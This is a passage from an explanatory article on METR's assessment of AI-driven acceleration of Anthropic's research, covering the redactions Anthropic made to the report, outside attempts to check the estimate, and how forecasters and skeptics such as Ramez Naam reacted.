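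### What Anthropic took out

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing parts. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, including key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment much more than was ideal. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

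One cut from the published text matters particularly to skeptics. An Anthropic researcher gave METR their favored interpretation of the evidence, but readers can see only that it was a factor other than AI.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks that worry METR worse. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but was still weighing it.

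A pessimist should take the argument about a roadmap seriously, but it applies better to some kinds of evidence than to others. A description of which research methods worked would help a rival more than an estimate of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving overall.

OpenAI, by contrast, published the perplexity of its models, which measures how well they predict text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked him and added, "More than Anthropic did!", as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The two cases are not quite equivalent, because perplexity shows OpenAI's progress but reveals little about its methods.

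McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including the company's status under its policy. It is unclear whether that analysis has appeared. Anthropic disclosed part of this information in November, when it gave the estimate of 1.88 in the Mythos 5.2 system card and told investors that it had met the threshold.

### Attempts to check the estimate

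METR's estimate depends heavily on the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, someone could argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend, but outsiders can't test them.

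A company that trains an unusually large model may make a large one-time jump and then return to its earlier pace. But if AI is speeding up the research itself, the faster trend should continue and may increase.

In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong tried to separate the two by having Anthropic's Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fit the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the figure to 1.69. The user concluded that METR was probably right about the present pace, but the speed-up had been closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough that the pattern could be noise. Because this check used METR's chart, any mistake in Anthropic's scores would affect both analyses.

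Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already questioned those scores before the assessment. It suggested that Anthropic might optimize its models more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would make its index higher than Epoch's public one. Epoch could check this for each model Anthropic releases.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration, but they did not settle how much came from AI. This does not necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor.

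METR could have avoided some of these arguments by agreeing with a skeptic beforehand on which models to count, where to divide the timeline and how to treat a jump. It published general questions about research acceleration in October, but the assessment had already been running for weeks.

On November 20, METR added evidence from its tests of public models, which other evaluators can also examine. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that models' AI research abilities are getting harder to measure.

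### Who changed their mind

Mowshowitz said he made only "minor updates" toward faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had already made the major ones. Peter Wildeford and Benjamin Todd, who write about AI forecasts, also treated the result as consistent with what they knew. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's earlier data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

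The result surprised other people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the project, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. These reactions are better evidence of persuasion than Mowshowitz's, but they come from people who already took the danger seriously.

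Suspicion about the share sale has been milder than it was over Mythos. The Associated Press story that KSL carried mentioned the sale only as background. In June, Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's earlier figures on its own speed were unaudited and came days after it filed to go public. METR reached its figure without payment, and Anthropic stopped it from printing the evidence that would have made the claim more convincing. Both facts weaken an objection a skeptic could raise, that METR's headline also helps to sell the shares because investors like a company whose products improve twice as fast.

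Ramez Naam responded from the skeptical side in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He called METR's staff honest and reported their estimate without disputing it, but he thought much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He called Anthropic's redactions "irresponsible" for a company that says AI will soon double its pace. It is unclear whether Gary Marcus, Arvind Narayanan or Sayash Kapoor has responded.

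His main objection is to benchmarks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he calculated that their models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Forecasts based on benchmark scores imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. If the same is true at Anthropic, a doubling in the growth of benchmark scores could mean a much smaller gain in real research.

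Naam said he used hardly any Anthropic data because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic could test his argument by publishing monthly figures on the length of the tasks Claude completes for the company's researchers.
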